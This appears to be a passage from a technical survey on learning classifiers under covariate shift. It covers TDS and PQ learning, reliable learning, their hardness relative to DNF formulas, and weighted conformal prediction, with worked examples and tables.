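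The amount of computation depends on the number of moments, which grows like k^(2ℓ). A decision tree of depth 3 is exactly a polynomial of degree 3, so the test covers moments up to degree 6. With k = 100 features, the test must compute about 1.3 billion averages. These algorithms are efficient in the theoretical sense that the exponent doesn't depend on k, but many are far from practical.

When no classifier in the class is perfect, the algorithm guarantees a test error of at most 32λ + ε, where λ is the joint error. Some dependence on λ is unavoidable, because when Q = P the learner must accept but cannot tell whether the test labels follow the training rule (λ = 0) or are all reversed (λ = 100%). Klivans and colleagues call this construction contrived, and the reversed labels violate covariate shift.

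### Halfspaces and regions of disagreement

A halfspace is a linear classifier, which labels inputs by which side of a flat boundary they fall on. Approximating a halfspace by polynomials to within error ε under a Gaussian P requires degree about 1/ε², ignoring constants, or 400 for an error of 5%. Klivans and colleagues found a faster method that checks where the test inputs lie.

Suppose first that the boundary passes through the origin, so that only its direction is unknown. The training data narrow the direction to a small range. Most inputs get the same label from every halfspace in that range, and the rest form the disagreement region. The learner accepts if few test inputs fall in this region. If Q = P and the range is narrow enough, few will. When the direction is known to within 1°, the region contains 1.1% of a two-dimensional Gaussian but about 14% of a 100-dimensional one, so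 more features require a more precise estimate.

The method fails if the boundary can lie far from the origin. With 100 features and a boundary at distance 10, a Gaussian input falls on the far side with probability below 10⁻²¹. Every training label is then the same, and the data contain no information about the boundary's direction. About half of the inputs drawn from P are more than 10 units from the origin, and all of these are in the disagreement region. Shrinking the region would take a number of examples exponential in k.

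If both labels occur in the training sample, the learner estimates the boundary and checks the disagreement region. If only one label occurs, the learner predicts it everywhere and uses low-degree moments to check that Q rarely produces extreme inputs in any direction. Suppose the boundary is at distance 4 from the origin, so that only one Gaussian input in 32,000 falls beyond it. If Q has the Gaussian's moments up to degree 6, the sixth power of an input's position along any direction averages 15, so at most 15/4⁶ ≈ 0.4% of Q can lie beyond the boundary. In general, moments up to a degree of order log(1/ε) are enough.

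The next table lists the main running times. O(·) omits constant factors, and Õ(·) also omits logarithmic factors. A log-concave distribution, such as a Gaussian, is one whose density has a concave logarithm. An isotropic distribution has mean zero and the same variance in every direction.

| Class | P | Setting | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces through the origin | Isotropic log-concave | Agnostic | Polynomial in k and 1/ε |
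| All halfspaces | Gaussian | Realizable | k^O(log(1/ε)) |
| All halfspaces | Gaussian or uniform | Agnostic | k^Õ(1/ε²) |
| Intersections of r halfspaces | Gaussian or uniform | Agnostic | k^Õ(r⁶/ε²) |
| Decision trees with s leaves | Uniform | Agnostic | k^O(log(s/ε)) |

The running time in the second row is shorter than what is believed possible for agnostic learning of halfspaces, even without covariate shift, because the realizable assumption makes learning much easier.

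### Classes that remain out of reach

Knowing P does not make TDS learning efficient for every class. Klivans and colleagues prove that, for error and failure rates of at most 10% and large enough k, TDS learning takes at least 2^(0.04k) training or test inputs for convex sets under a Gaussian P and for monotone functions under a uniform P. A function is monotone if changing a feature from −1 to +1 never changes the label from +1 to −1. Both lower bounds hold even when the true rule is in the class. Ordinary learning of either class takes time of about 2^√k, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 10,000 features, the exponent is 400 for TDS learning and 100 for ordinary learning.

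A construction with convex sets illustrates the difficulty. Take a ball that contains half the mass of a Gaussian P, and let Q be uniform over exponentially many points drawn from P. A learner with far fewer samples gets no repeats, so it cannot tell Q from P and has to accept. Now toss a coin for each of Q's points inside the ball, and on heads slice off a thin cap of the ball that contains the point, which leaves the set convex. In high dimensions each cap has such a tiny probability under P that the training labels stay the same, and it almost never contains another of Q's points. But the labels of half of Q's points now depend on coin tosses the learner cannot see, so its expected error on Q is at least about 25%.

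In ordinary learning, a fresh labelled sample would expose such an error. Here the fresh sample would have to come from Q.

### Testing one classifier at a time

Moment matching checks Q without considering h, the classifier that the learner is about to return. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) tests Q for h alone. Its localized discrepancy distance measures how much more often h can disagree with another classifier under Q than under P, whereas the ordinary discrepancy distance compares every pair of classifiers.

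The test estimates the average of h(x) times each low-degree product of features. These averages are called the Chow parameters of h. The learner rejects if they, or the ordinary moments, differ between Q and P. With labels of +1 and −1, the probability that h and f disagree is (1 − E[h·f])/2. Since f lies between the sandwiching polynomials,

E_Q[h·f] ≥ E_Q[h·p_up] − E_Q[p_up − p_down].

The first term on the right is a sum of Chow parameters and the second is a sum of moments, so each has almost the same value under P as under Q. So if h and f rarely disagree under P, they also rarely disagree under Q.

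This argument uses the average gap between the polynomials instead of the average squared gap. The weaker requirement is called L1 sandwiching and the stronger one L2 sandwiching. For example, a gap of 100 on one input in 10,000 adds only 0.01 to the average gap but 1 to the average squared gap. For constant-depth circuits of logic gates with size s, the best known L1 degree is a power of log s, while the best known L2 degree grows with a power of s.

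The error guarantee also improves, from 32λ + ε to λ + opt + O(ε), where opt is the smallest training risk in the class. If λ is 2%, the first bound is at least 64% and the second is at most about 4%.

When the training and test distributions are the same, this bound is 3·opt, like the earlier one with the HΔH distance, although an ordinary agnostic learner can achieve opt + ε. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) removes the opt term by requiring a condition called shift multiaccuracy: for every f in the class, the rate at which h disagrees with f on Q is at most f's error on P plus ε. Taking f to be the classifier that attains λ gives h a test error of at most λ + ε. The condition involves no test labels, so a learner can aim for it directly.

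When there is no shift, an efficient learner of this kind could be converted into an efficient agnostic learner, so hardness results for agnostic learning also apply here. For halfspaces under a Gaussian P, Stavropoulos proves a lower bound of k^Ω(1/ε), where Ω(1/ε) means at least a constant times 1/ε. The bound applies to algorithms that use the data only through approximate averages, including gradient descent and moment methods. The best known upper bound is k^Õ(1/ε²), so the right exponent is unknown.

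### Tolerating harmless shifts

A few extreme inputs can make a moment test reject a test set. Suppose one test input in a million has x₁ = 100 and the rest follow a standard Gaussian. The total variation distance from the Gaussian is about 0.000001, so even a mistake on every such input would barely affect the error. But the average of x₁⁴ rises from 3 to 103, and the learner rejects the test set if it contains such an input.

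One remedy is to test only the properties of the test inputs that matter for the classifier h. Suppose P is Gaussian and the true rule gives each label to at least a share ε of P. For intersections of r halfspaces, Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues prove that if h nearly agrees with the true rule under P, the two can differ only near h's boundary or far from the origin. The learner then needs to check only that few test inputs lie in those regions. It accepts every Q whose projection onto any direction has a bounded density and a bounded fourth moment, including distributions with several peaks or heavy tails.

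The check takes time polynomial in k, r and 1/ε, so a user with modest resources could run it on someone else's trained model. Training is much slower because its running time includes a factor of exp(O(r⁵/ε)). For two halfspaces and ε = 10%, this factor is e³²⁰ if we ignore constants.

*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) keeps the generality of the polynomial method and gives tolerant TDS learners, which must accept whenever the total variation distance between P and Q is at most a chosen threshold θ. The transfer argument needs only upper limits, and still works if the average of p² under Q is at most a constant multiple of its average under P for every polynomial p of degree ℓ. When the test data violate this condition, the algorithm removes the inputs responsible.

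1. Among polynomials whose square averages at most 1 under P, find the p whose square has the largest average over the remaining test inputs.
2. If that average is below a set limit, stop.
3. Otherwise, find a threshold that p² exceeds far more often on the test inputs than under P. Reject every input above the threshold and return to step 1.

The threshold in step 3 always exists. The average of p² is the integral, over all thresholds, of the probability that p² exceeds the threshold. If the average is much larger on the test inputs than under P, some of these probabilities must be much larger too. This threshold could remove the outlier at 100 with almost no loss, because P practically never produces such inputs.

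For a parameter α between 0 and 1, the algorithm keeps the average of p² on accepted test inputs within 200/α times its average under P. It rejects at most α·TV(P, Q) + ε/2 of P's probability mass. A smaller α means fewer rejections but a looser bound on the average of p² over accepted inputs. The tolerant TDS learner built on this procedure has error at most O(λ) + 2θ + ε. With θ = 2% and a perfect classifier in the class, this bound is 4% + ε. The learner also accepts, with high probability, any Q whose density ratio to P is at most 2.

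Because the procedure rejects individual inputs, it also gives efficient PQ learning. For halfspaces under a Gaussian P in the realizable setting, it runs in time k^O(log(1/ε)), whereas earlier PQ algorithms took time exponential in a power of k. In the agnostic setting, PQ learning takes longer than TDS learning, with a running time of k^Õ(1/ε⁴) for halfspaces. The error on accepted inputs is O(λ/η) + ε, where η is the rejection rate under P. Setting η near √λ makes both the error and the rejection rate of order √λ, which matches the limit that Goldwasser and colleagues proved.

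For halfspaces through the origin, a PQ learner can reject the disagreement region and needs no test inputs. One can turn any PQ learner into a tolerant TDS learner by measuring the fraction of test inputs it rejects. That fraction should be at most about η + θ if Q is within θ of P, so the TDS learner can reject the whole test set when the fraction is larger. Klivans, Patel and colleagues show that the two models are equivalent when neither distribution is restricted.

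### Iterative Chow Filtering

The algorithms of Goel and colleagues require L2 sandwiching. *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (2026) improved the known degrees for many geometric classes but left open whether L1 sandwiching is enough for PQ learning. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, May 2026) showed that L1 sandwiching is enough.

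Earlier work used Chow parameters to show that L1 sandwiching is sufficient for TDS learning, but a PQ learner cannot always make these parameters match between the training inputs and the accepted test inputs. Suppose P is uniform on [−1, 1], Q is uniform on [0, 1], and the classifier h labels an input 1 if it is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. A selective classifier that rejects little of P must accept nearly all inputs in [0, 1]. The average of h over accepted test inputs is then close to 1, while its average under P is 1/2. The learner cannot close this gap without rejecting too much of P, even though h may be perfectly accurate.

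The new condition asks for domination up to a factor R instead of equality. For every polynomial p of degree ℓ that is never negative, it requires

E_Q[h·p·s] ≤ R·E_P[h·p] and E_Q[(1 − h)·p·s] ≤ R·E_P[(1 − h)·p],

up to small errors, where s(x) is 1 if the learner accepts x and 0 otherwise. In the example, both inequalities hold for R = 2 without any rejections. Q is twice as dense as P from 0 to 1, so the two sides of the first are equal, and the left side of the second is zero.

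To see why this is enough, consider the inputs where h gives the label 1 but the true rule f gives 0. Their share is the average of h·(1 − f), which is at most the average of h·(1 − p_down). Since 1 − p_down is a nonnegative polynomial, its average over accepted test inputs is at most R times its average under P. This average under P exceeds the share of such mistakes under P by at most the average gap between the sandwiching polynomials. The same reasoning with p_up bounds the opposite mistakes, so accepted errors on Q are at most about R times the errors on P.

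The algorithm first learns h by fitting a polynomial with the smallest average absolute error on the training data. It then discards test inputs on which some polynomial takes an extreme value, and filters the rest.

1. Consider polynomials p of degree ℓ for which h·|p| has a very small average under P, and likewise for 1 − h. Find the one with the largest average of h·p, or of (1 − h)·p, over the remaining test inputs.
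2. If that average is at most ε, stop.
3. Otherwise, find a threshold that h·|p|, or (1 − h)·|p|, exceeds at least R times as often on the remaining test inputs as under P. Reject all inputs above the threshold and return to step 1.

Each rejected region's probability under P is at most 1/R times the fraction of the test sample it removes. Each test point can be removed only once, so these fractions sum to at most 1, and the total rejection rate on P is at most about 1/R. The loop ends because each round removes at least a fixed fraction of the original test sample.

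To reject at most a share η of P, the learner sets R = 1/η. If λ_P and λ_Q are the training and test risks of the classifier that attains λ, the error on accepted test inputs is at most

λ_Q + (λ_P + opt)/η + ε.

If λ_P and opt are each 0.5% and η is 10%, the middle term is 10%. In the realizable setting only ε remains, and both ε and η can be made small, though this requires a higher degree.

The following table compares running times for PQ learning with constant error and rejection rates. A polynomial threshold function labels an input by the sign of a polynomial. A DNF formula is an "or" of terms, each an "and" of features or their negations.

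| Class | P | Iterative Chow Filtering | Before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree-2 polynomial threshold functions | Uniform | Polynomial in k | 2^O(k) |
| Constant-degree polynomial threshold functions | Gaussian | Polynomial in k | Exponential in a power of k |
| Functions of a constant number of halfspaces | Isotropic log-concave | Polynomial in k | None |
| DNF formulas of size s | Uniform | k^O(log² s) | k^Õ(√s) |
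| Circuits of size s and depth t | Uniform | k^((log s)^O(t)) | k^(√s·(log s)^O(t)), formulas only |

The time for DNF formulas is called quasipolynomial because its exponent grows only like a power of a logarithm. It essentially matches what is known for ordinary learning without a shift. The improvement is in how fast the exponent grows with the formula's size s. With base-2 logarithms and no constants, log² s and √s are both 256 when s is 65,536, and no computer could carry out k²⁵⁶ steps. When s is one million, log² s is about 400 and √s is 1,000.

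The method also requires P to be hypercontractive, which limits how often polynomials of its inputs can take extreme values. Gaussians, other log-concave distributions and independent yes-or-no features satisfy this condition. Whether efficient PQ learning requires sandwiching polynomials is an open question.

### When the assumption about P is false

A wrong assumption about P can invalidate the guarantee without triggering a rejection. Suppose a learner for halfspaces through the origin is designed for Gaussian inputs in the plane, but all its training inputs lie on the horizontal axis. Every boundary except that axis divides these inputs into left and right, so many boundaries fit the labels perfectly. The learner might return a vertical one when the true boundary is tilted 80° away from it. If the test inputs are Gaussian, they pass every comparison with the Gaussian, so the learner accepts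 them and mislabels 80/180, or about 44%.

Proving that P is Gaussian would again take exponentially many samples, but the learner can check the properties its proof relies on. In the example, the training inputs have a vertical variance of 0 instead of 1, which the learner can detect from a second-degree moment. For moment matching in the realizable setting, the learner only needs to run the same moment test on the training inputs as on the test inputs. The transfer argument then applies directly to the two samples, with no assumption about P.

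Testable learning, which Rubinfeld and Vasilyan introduced in 2023, provides such checks for ordinary agnostic learning. Klivans and colleagues point out that a learner can combine the two kinds of test. For halfspaces through the origin, the combined learner would assume nothing about P or Q. It would accept with high probability when Q is isotropic log-concave and P satisfies a slightly stronger version of that condition. They left the formal statement to later work.

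Such a test detects a false assumption but doesn't make the data usable. Photographs or medical records are unlikely to have Gaussian moments, so a learner that required them would reject the training set before seeing any inputs from Q. Goel and colleagues list the small range of permitted training distributions as the main limitation of their results. Klivans, Patel and colleagues avoid the assumption for halfspaces by letting the learner request labels for inputs it chooses from P's support before it sees the test set. With such queries, they obtain an efficient PQ learner for arbitrary P and Q.

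## The computational cost of assuming nothing about either distribution

A learner can have enough data to meet a guarantee but no fast way to compute a classifier that meets it. Conjunctions are a simple example. A conjunction labels an input 1 if all its conditions hold, as in "the message contains a link and the sender is unknown". With 100 yes-or-no features there are 3¹⁰⁰ conjunctions, because each one can require, forbid or ignore each feature. When Q = P, about 2,300 labelled examples are enough to learn one with 5% error and 99% confidence. The computation is also easy, because the learner can start with every possible condition and delete any that fail on an example labelled 1.

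Allowing an arbitrary shift affects the computation needed for learning much more than the amount of data needed. Kalai and Kanade note that the number of examples needed is polynomial in the VC dimension for realizable, agnostic and PQ learning. But nobody knows a fast way to run Rejectron's search for alternative classifiers over conjunctions, and with 100 Boolean variables there are 3¹⁰⁰ conjunctions, too many to try one by one.

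TDS learning has a similar gap. With unlimited computing power, a learner could use the discrepancy distance to achieve a test error of 2λ + ε. But Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan point out that all known algorithms for computing this distance take exponential time, even for halfspaces and decision trees.

### Reliable learning

PQ learning matches the difficulty of reliable learning, an older problem without distribution shift. In reliable learning, which Kalai, Kanade and Mansour introduced, the labels can be arbitrary, but the learner must almost entirely avoid one kind of error. *Distribution-Independent Reliable Learning* (Kanade and Thaler, 2014) gives the example of a spam filter, where losing an important message is much worse than letting some spam through.

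A positive reliable learner must meet two conditions with high probability:

- False positives make up at most a share ε of all inputs.
- False negatives make up at most opt₊ + ε, where opt₊ is the lowest false negative rate of any classifier in the class that has no false positives.

Suppose 40% of messages are spam, and the best rule that never flags a legitimate message catches three quarters of it. Then opt₊ is 10%. With ε = 1%, the learner may wrongly flag at most 1% of all messages and miss spam amounting to at most 11% of all messages. Another rule in the class might make both kinds of mistake but have a total error of only 3%. An agnostic learner would have to compete with that rule, but a positive reliable learner does not. Negative reliable learning swaps the two errors, and reliable learning without a qualifier requires both versions.

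Reliable learning is at least as hard as realizable learning, because a perfect classifier, when one exists, makes neither kind of error, so the learner must come close to matching it. Kalai, Kanade and Mansour proved that reliable learning is no harder than agnostic learning.

How hard it is to learn without false positives depends on the class. A disjunction labels an input 1 if at least one of its conditions holds. To learn one, a learner can keep only the conditions that hold for no example labeled 0. The result catches as many positives as any disjunction that has no false positives on the examples. Conjunctions have no similarly simple method, because many of them may exclude every example labeled 0 while catching different positives, and the learner has to find one that catches nearly as many as the best.

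### Slice-and-Dice

Rejectron relies on ERM, which has the full difficulty of agnostic learning. Kalai and Kanade's algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, needs only a reliable learner.

1. Learn a classifier c with low error on P from the labelled training data.
2. Slice the input space into the part where c predicts 0 and the part where it predicts 1.
3. For the first part, build an artificial dataset. Half of it consists of training examples with their true labels. The other half consists of test inputs that the algorithm has not yet rejected, all with the label 1.
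4. Run a positive reliable learner on this dataset. Stop if the resulting classifier labels less than a share ε/2 of the remaining test inputs 1.
5. Otherwise, reject every input in this part that the new classifier labels 1. Return to step 3 unless at most a share ε of Q remains.
6. Do the same for the second part, with the labels reversed.

The error bound holds because the true rule f has no false positives on the artificial dataset, where only training examples can be labeled 0. The reliable learner must therefore label nearly as many of the remaining test inputs 1 as f does. If it labels few of them 1, f does too, so c's prediction of 0 is right for nearly all of them.

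The rejection bound holds because the reliable learner makes almost no false positives, so each round rejects few training inputs whose true label is 0. Any training inputs in this part labeled 1 are mistakes by c, which are rare. With ε = 10%, each round removes at least 5% of the remaining test inputs, so there are at most 45 rounds.

Kalai and Kanade use four points in the plane to show why slicing is necessary. P is uniform over two opposite points, u and −u, and Q is uniform over those two and another opposite pair, v and −v. The class consists of halfspaces through the origin. The labels of u and −u do not determine those of v and −v, so the learner must reject the second pair but not the first. No halfspace through the origin can pick out the second pair, because v and −v fall on opposite sides of the boundary. After slicing, v might share a part with u, and −v with −u. A halfspace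 can then separate the two points in each part.

### Why conjunctions are hard

Kalai and Kanade also prove the converse, that any PQ learner can be used for reliable learning. In the spam example, the legitimate messages serve as training inputs, all labeled 0, and the spam serves as test inputs. The filter flags every message that the PQ learner rejects or labels 1. A PQ learner can keep both rejections and errors low on training inputs, so the filter flags few legitimate messages. The learner's guarantee must also hold for every rule that fits the training labels, including the best rule that never flags a legitimate message, so the filter misses little of the spam that this rule would catch. Reliable learning and PQ learning are therefore equally hard, up to polynomial factors.

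This equivalence connects conjunctions to DNF formulas, which join several conjunctions with "or". Suppose a formula has ten conjunctions and half of all inputs have the label 1. None of the conjunctions holds for an input with the label 0, and at least one of them holds for at least a tenth of the inputs with the label 1. A positive reliable learner for conjunctions must therefore find a classifier that correctly labels nearly a tenth of the positives and has almost no false positives, which makes it right about 55% of the time. Boosting, which combines many weak classifiers, can then produce an accurate one.

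A fast PQ learner for conjunctions would therefore give a fast learner for DNF formulas when there is no shift. Finding such a learner has been an open problem since Valiant's 1984 paper. *Faster exact learning of k-term DNFs with membership and equivalence queries* (2025) cites a 2004 algorithm by Klivans and Servedio that takes time 2^Õ(k^(1/3)) for k features.

The next table compares three classes when the input distributions are arbitrary. A parity labels an input 1 if an odd number of chosen features are 1, and a majority labels it 1 if more than half of them are.

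| Class | Realizable, Q = P | Reliable or PQ | Agnostic, Q = P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parities | Polynomial | Polynomial | No efficient algorithm known |
| Conjunctions | Polynomial | At least as hard as DNF formulas | 2^Õ(√k) |
| Majorities | Polynomial | 2^Õ(√k) | Exponential in k for known algorithms |

For parities, a PQ learner can use linear algebra. The labels of two inputs determine the label of their sum, where each feature is added modulo 2. The learner therefore labels every input that is a sum of training inputs and rejects the rest. It makes no errors under any Q, and with enough training data it rarely rejects an input from P. Agnostic learning of parities seems much harder, and several cryptographic systems depend on the difficulty of learning them from noisy labels.

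### From rejecting test sets to rejecting inputs

Klivans, Patel and colleagues proved in May 2026 that TDS learning and PQ learning are equally hard, up to polynomial factors, when P and Q are arbitrary. TDS learning looks easier because the learner can reject the whole test set without identifying the unusual inputs. Turning a PQ learner into a TDS learner is easy, and the new proof shows how to turn any TDS learner into a PQ learner.

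If the TDS learner accepts the test set, the PQ learner can use its classifier and reject nothing. If the TDS learner rejects, its decision contains a little information about individual inputs. Suppose the TDS learner uses 1,000 test inputs and accepts 99% of the time when they all come from P, but only 49% of the time when they all come from Q. If we replace the inputs from P with inputs from Q one at a time, the acceptance rate falls by 50 percentage points in total, so at least one replacement lowers it by 0.05 points or more.

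This gives a test for a single input. The algorithm fixes the training sample and the other 999 inputs, puts the new input in that position, and checks whether the TDS learner accepts. It uses random trials to find fixed inputs for which inputs from P pass slightly more often than inputs from Q. With m test inputs, the difference in pass rates is of order 1/m.

The next step is to combine many weak tests into a strong one. AdaBoost, a standard boosting method, gives more weight to inputs that earlier tests got wrong and then looks for a new test on the reweighted data. Here, reweighting would replace P and Q with new distributions P′ and Q′, and the TDS learner might accept Q′. If it did, it would return a classifier that is accurate on Q′ but possibly wrong on much of Q, and there would be no rejection from which to build the next test.

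Klivans, Patel and colleagues instead adapt a boosting method that Long and Servedio published in 2005. It sorts inputs with a branching program, in which each input moves down a triangular grid of nodes. At each node, a weak test sends the input left or right. Inputs from P tend to drift right and those from Q left. A bias of order 1/m outweighs the random movement after about m² levels. Different paths can meet at the same node, so level t has only t nodes.

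At each node, the algorithm runs the TDS learner again on the inputs from P and Q that reach it. A rejection provides the weak test for that node. If the learner accepts, sorting stops there, and its classifier is accurate on exactly the part of Q that arrives at the node. The process divides the input space into three kinds of region:

- **Accepted by the TDS learner.** The PQ learner uses the classifier for that region.
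- **Rare under P.** The PQ learner rejects these inputs. If each region's probability under P is at most ε times its probability under Q, the total rejection rate on P is at most ε.
- **Rare under Q.** The PQ learner can give any answer, because the resulting errors make up at most a share ε of Q.

The total error and the rejection rate are both at most a constant times ε. The running time is polynomial but can still be enormous. With m = 1,000 and ε = 1%, the branching program has about 4.6 million levels and 10 trillion nodes, ignoring constants.

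The sorting also changes the training distribution at each node, so the TDS learner must work for all of these distributions. A learner designed for Gaussian inputs might fail on the part of a Gaussian that reaches a given node. Klivans, Patel and colleagues leave open whether the equivalence holds for a fixed P. They mention constant-depth circuits under a uniform P as a case with an efficient TDS learner but no known efficient PQ learner. Chandrasekaran and colleagues gave an efficient PQ learner for this case the same month, using Iterative Chow Filtering.

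### Halfspaces without assumptions on P

The equivalence gave the first evidence that distribution-free TDS learning of halfspaces is hard. An intersection of r halfspaces labels an input 1 only if every halfspace does. As with DNF formulas, some halfspace in the intersection therefore labels at least 1/r of the 0s and all of the 1s correctly. A reliable learner can find such a halfspace if its tolerance is small compared with 1/r. TDS learning of halfspaces with error ε is thus at least as hard as ordinary learning of intersections of about 1/ε halfspaces, or about 20 for ε = 5%, ignoring constants.

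No known algorithm learns intersections of even two halfspaces in polynomial time under arbitrary distributions. An input labelled 0 lies outside at least one of the halfspaces, but the learner cannot tell which. *Learning Functions of Halfspaces* (Alman, Patel and Servedio, 2026) gave the first algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than the number of features, k. For a fixed number of halfspaces, the exponent is √k times a power of log k, so with 10,000 features the algorithm would take 2¹⁰⁰ steps even without the log factor.

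A margin, which means that no input lies too close to the boundary, usually makes halfspaces easier to learn. According to *Learning Intersections of Two Margin Halfspaces under Factorizable Distributions* (2025), the classical Perceptron algorithm learns a halfspace with margin γ in time about k/(γ²ε) when Q = P. But a conjunction of yes-or-no features is itself a halfspace with a margin. For example, "all of these j features are 1" means that their sum exceeds j − ½, and a sum of whole numbers is always at least ½ away from that threshold. After scaling, the margin shrinks only polynomially in k, so a TDS learner that was efficient for all such margins would also solve the DNF problem. The argument does not cover margins that stay fixed as k grows.

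Unless someone finds a fast algorithm for DNF formulas, efficient TDS or PQ learning of halfspaces requires either an assumption about P or information beyond labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs.

### Asking for labels before the test

Klivans, Patel and colleagues show that label queries made before the test set arrives provide enough information. Their algorithm for a boundary through the origin works as follows.

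1. Apply a Forster transform to the training inputs. This linear change of coordinates, followed by rescaling each input to length 1, spreads the inputs evenly over all directions. At least a share 1/(4k) of them then have a margin of 1/(2√k) or more. If too many inputs lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, the algorithm works within that subspace instead.
2. Query the labels of random Gaussian points in the new coordinates. Multiply each point by its label, +1 or −1, and take the average. The result estimates the direction perpendicular to the boundary.
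3. Answer only on inputs far enough from the estimated boundary that the remaining uncertainty cannot change their label.
4. Remove the training inputs that step 3 covers, and repeat with the rest.

Each round covers at least 1/(4k) of the remaining training inputs, so after 4k·ln(2/ε) rounds at most a fraction ε/2 of the inputs remains uncovered. With k = 100 features and ε = 10%, this takes about 1,200 rounds. A new input goes through the same sequence of transformations, and the learner rejects it if no round produces a confident prediction.

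With high probability, the resulting classifier is right on every input it answers, whatever Q is, and rejects at most a fraction ε of inputs from P. It needs no test inputs. This is the kind of classifier Rivest and Sloan sought in 1988. The queries help because they locate the boundary even where P produces no inputs.

With the constants in the proof and a 1% chance of failure, the example above requires about 1.7 trillion labels. The queries can also be unnatural. If the inputs are photographs, a random point may be an image of noise that nobody can label.

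### Proved and conditional hardness

The reductions from DNF formulas are proved, but the barrier they give for conjunctions depends on the unproved assumption that DNF formulas are hard to learn. A fast algorithm for learning DNF formulas would remove that barrier. The √(d/n) limit on PQ learning needs no unproved assumption, because it concerns how much information the data contain.

Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, distinguishes two kinds of conditional hardness results. The first assumes only that NP-hard problems have no fast algorithms, but it applies only to learners that must output a particular form of classifier, so a learner that can output something else may still be fast. For example, *Tight Bounds for Learning Polyhedra with a Margin* (2026) describes such a result for learners that must output an intersection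 of two halfspaces.

The second kind of hardness result applies to every form of output but needs the stronger assumption that some problem is hard on typical random instances. *On the Hardness of Learning Regular Expressions* (2025) lists three such assumptions, each of which would make DNF formulas hard to learn: one about random logical constraints, one about simple generators of random-looking bits, and one about parities of a few features with noisy labels. Similar assumptions rule out polynomial-time algorithms for learning intersections of halfspaces when the number of halfspaces grows as a power of k, but they have not settled the case of two halfspaces.

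These results describe the worst case. In the reduction from DNF formulas, the formula is false on every training input and true on every test input. A change of hospital or camera need not produce such a shift. Kalai and Kanade report no experiments, but they suggest implementing the reliable learner with an ordinary classifier, for instance by giving examples labeled 0 a very high weight or by predicting 1 only when the classifier is most confident.

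With such a substitute, the user can still check the rejection rate on P with fresh training inputs. The error on Q is harder to check. If the substitute misses a classifier that would have exposed a group of doubtful test inputs, Slice-and-Dice stops early and still classifies them. Without test labels, the user cannot tell this apart from a case where nothing more needed rejecting.

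## Prediction sets that keep their coverage under shift

Conformal prediction leaves the trained model unchanged, so it avoids the computationally intensive searches of PQ and TDS learning. It turns the model's predictions into sets of labels, or intervals of values, with a coverage guarantee such as 90%. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed the framework in the 1990s.

### Split conformal prediction

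The most common version sets aside a calibration set of n labelled examples that the model did not train on. For a coverage of 1 − α, it takes four steps.

1. Choose a score s(x, y) that is large when the label y would be surprising for the input x. For a numerical prediction μ(x), the usual score is the absolute error |y − μ(x)|.
2. Compute the score of every calibration example.
3. Let the threshold t be the k-th smallest score, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. If k exceeds n, t is infinite.
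4. For a new input x, return every label y with s(x, y) ≤ t.

With absolute errors, the result is the interval μ(x) ± t. For 90% coverage and 100 calibration examples, t is the 91st smallest error.

The proof requires only that the calibration examples and the test example are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The test score is then equally likely to have any of the 101 ranks, so it is among the 91 smallest with probability 91/101, or 90.1%. This holds for any distribution P, any model and any score, provided Q = P. A worse model gives wider intervals but has the same coverage.

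The argument fails under covariate shift because a test input from Q may be more likely to have a large error than a calibration input from P. In the two-group example, suppose a model's absolute errors are spread evenly from 0 to 10 in group A and from 0 to 20 in group B. With a very large calibration set from P, the 90% threshold is about 9.5, which covers 95% of group A and 47% of group B. When group B grows from 10% to 90% of the population, coverage falls from 90% to 52%. The threshold would have to be 17.8 to cover 90% of Q.

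The same weakness appears on real data. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) built 95% intervals on nine regression datasets and then reweighted the test inputs along the direction in which they varied most. Coverage often fell below 95%, sometimes far below, even when the shift was small.

### Weighting the calibration scores

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) replaces step 3 with a weighted version, which restores the guarantee when the density ratio w is known.

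1. Compute w for every calibration input and for the test input.
2. Divide each of these n + 1 numbers by their sum, so that the resulting weights add up to 1.
3. Place each calibration example's weight at its score. Place the test input's weight at infinity, because its score is unknown.
4. Let t be the smallest value that has at least 1 − α of the total weight at or below it.

Any constant factor in w cancels in the second step, so the learner needs the ratio only up to scale.

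If all n + 1 examples are shuffled, nobody knows which one came from Q. If it was example i, the joint density is the product of all the training densities times w(x_i). The labels contribute the same factor in every case because p(y|x) has not changed, so the probability that example i came from Q is proportional to w(x_i). The test score is therefore a random draw from the weighted scores, and it lies at or below their (1 − α)-quantile with probability at least 1 − α. Replacing the test score with infinity can only raise this threshold, so coverage stays at least 1 − α.

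Suppose the calibration set has 90 examples from group A, each with w = 1/9, and 10 from group B, each with w = 9. For a test input from group B, the weights sum to 10 + 90 + 9 = 109. The test input's share is 9/109, or about 8.3%, which leaves 91.7% on finite scores. That is enough for a 90% set but not for a 95% set, so the 95% set is unbounded. The table assumes that the largest errors are all in group B.

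| Test input from | Weight at infinity | 90% threshold | 95% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.1% | Second-largest score in B | Largest score in B |
| Group B | 8.3% | Largest score in B | Infinite |

A bounded 95% set for group B would require 171 calibration examples in the same proportions. Without a shift, 19 would be enough.

The method also requires P to cover every input that Q can produce, a condition that *KMM-CP* (2026) restates for weights from kernel mean matching. As an input becomes rarer under P, its density ratio grows and the prediction set expands towards all possible labels, which is sensible when data are missing. An estimated ratio may stay moderate for such inputs, which would make the set look more informative than it is.

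Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, with five features each. In each of 5,000 random splits, they fitted a linear regression to a quarter of the data and calibrated on another quarter, aiming for 90% coverage. They created the shift by resampling the remaining half with probabilities that depended exponentially on two of the features.

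| Test data | Calibration | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | Unweighted | 90.2% |
| Shifted | Unweighted | 82.2% |
| Shifted | True weights | 90.8% |
| Shifted | Weights from logistic regression | 91.0% |
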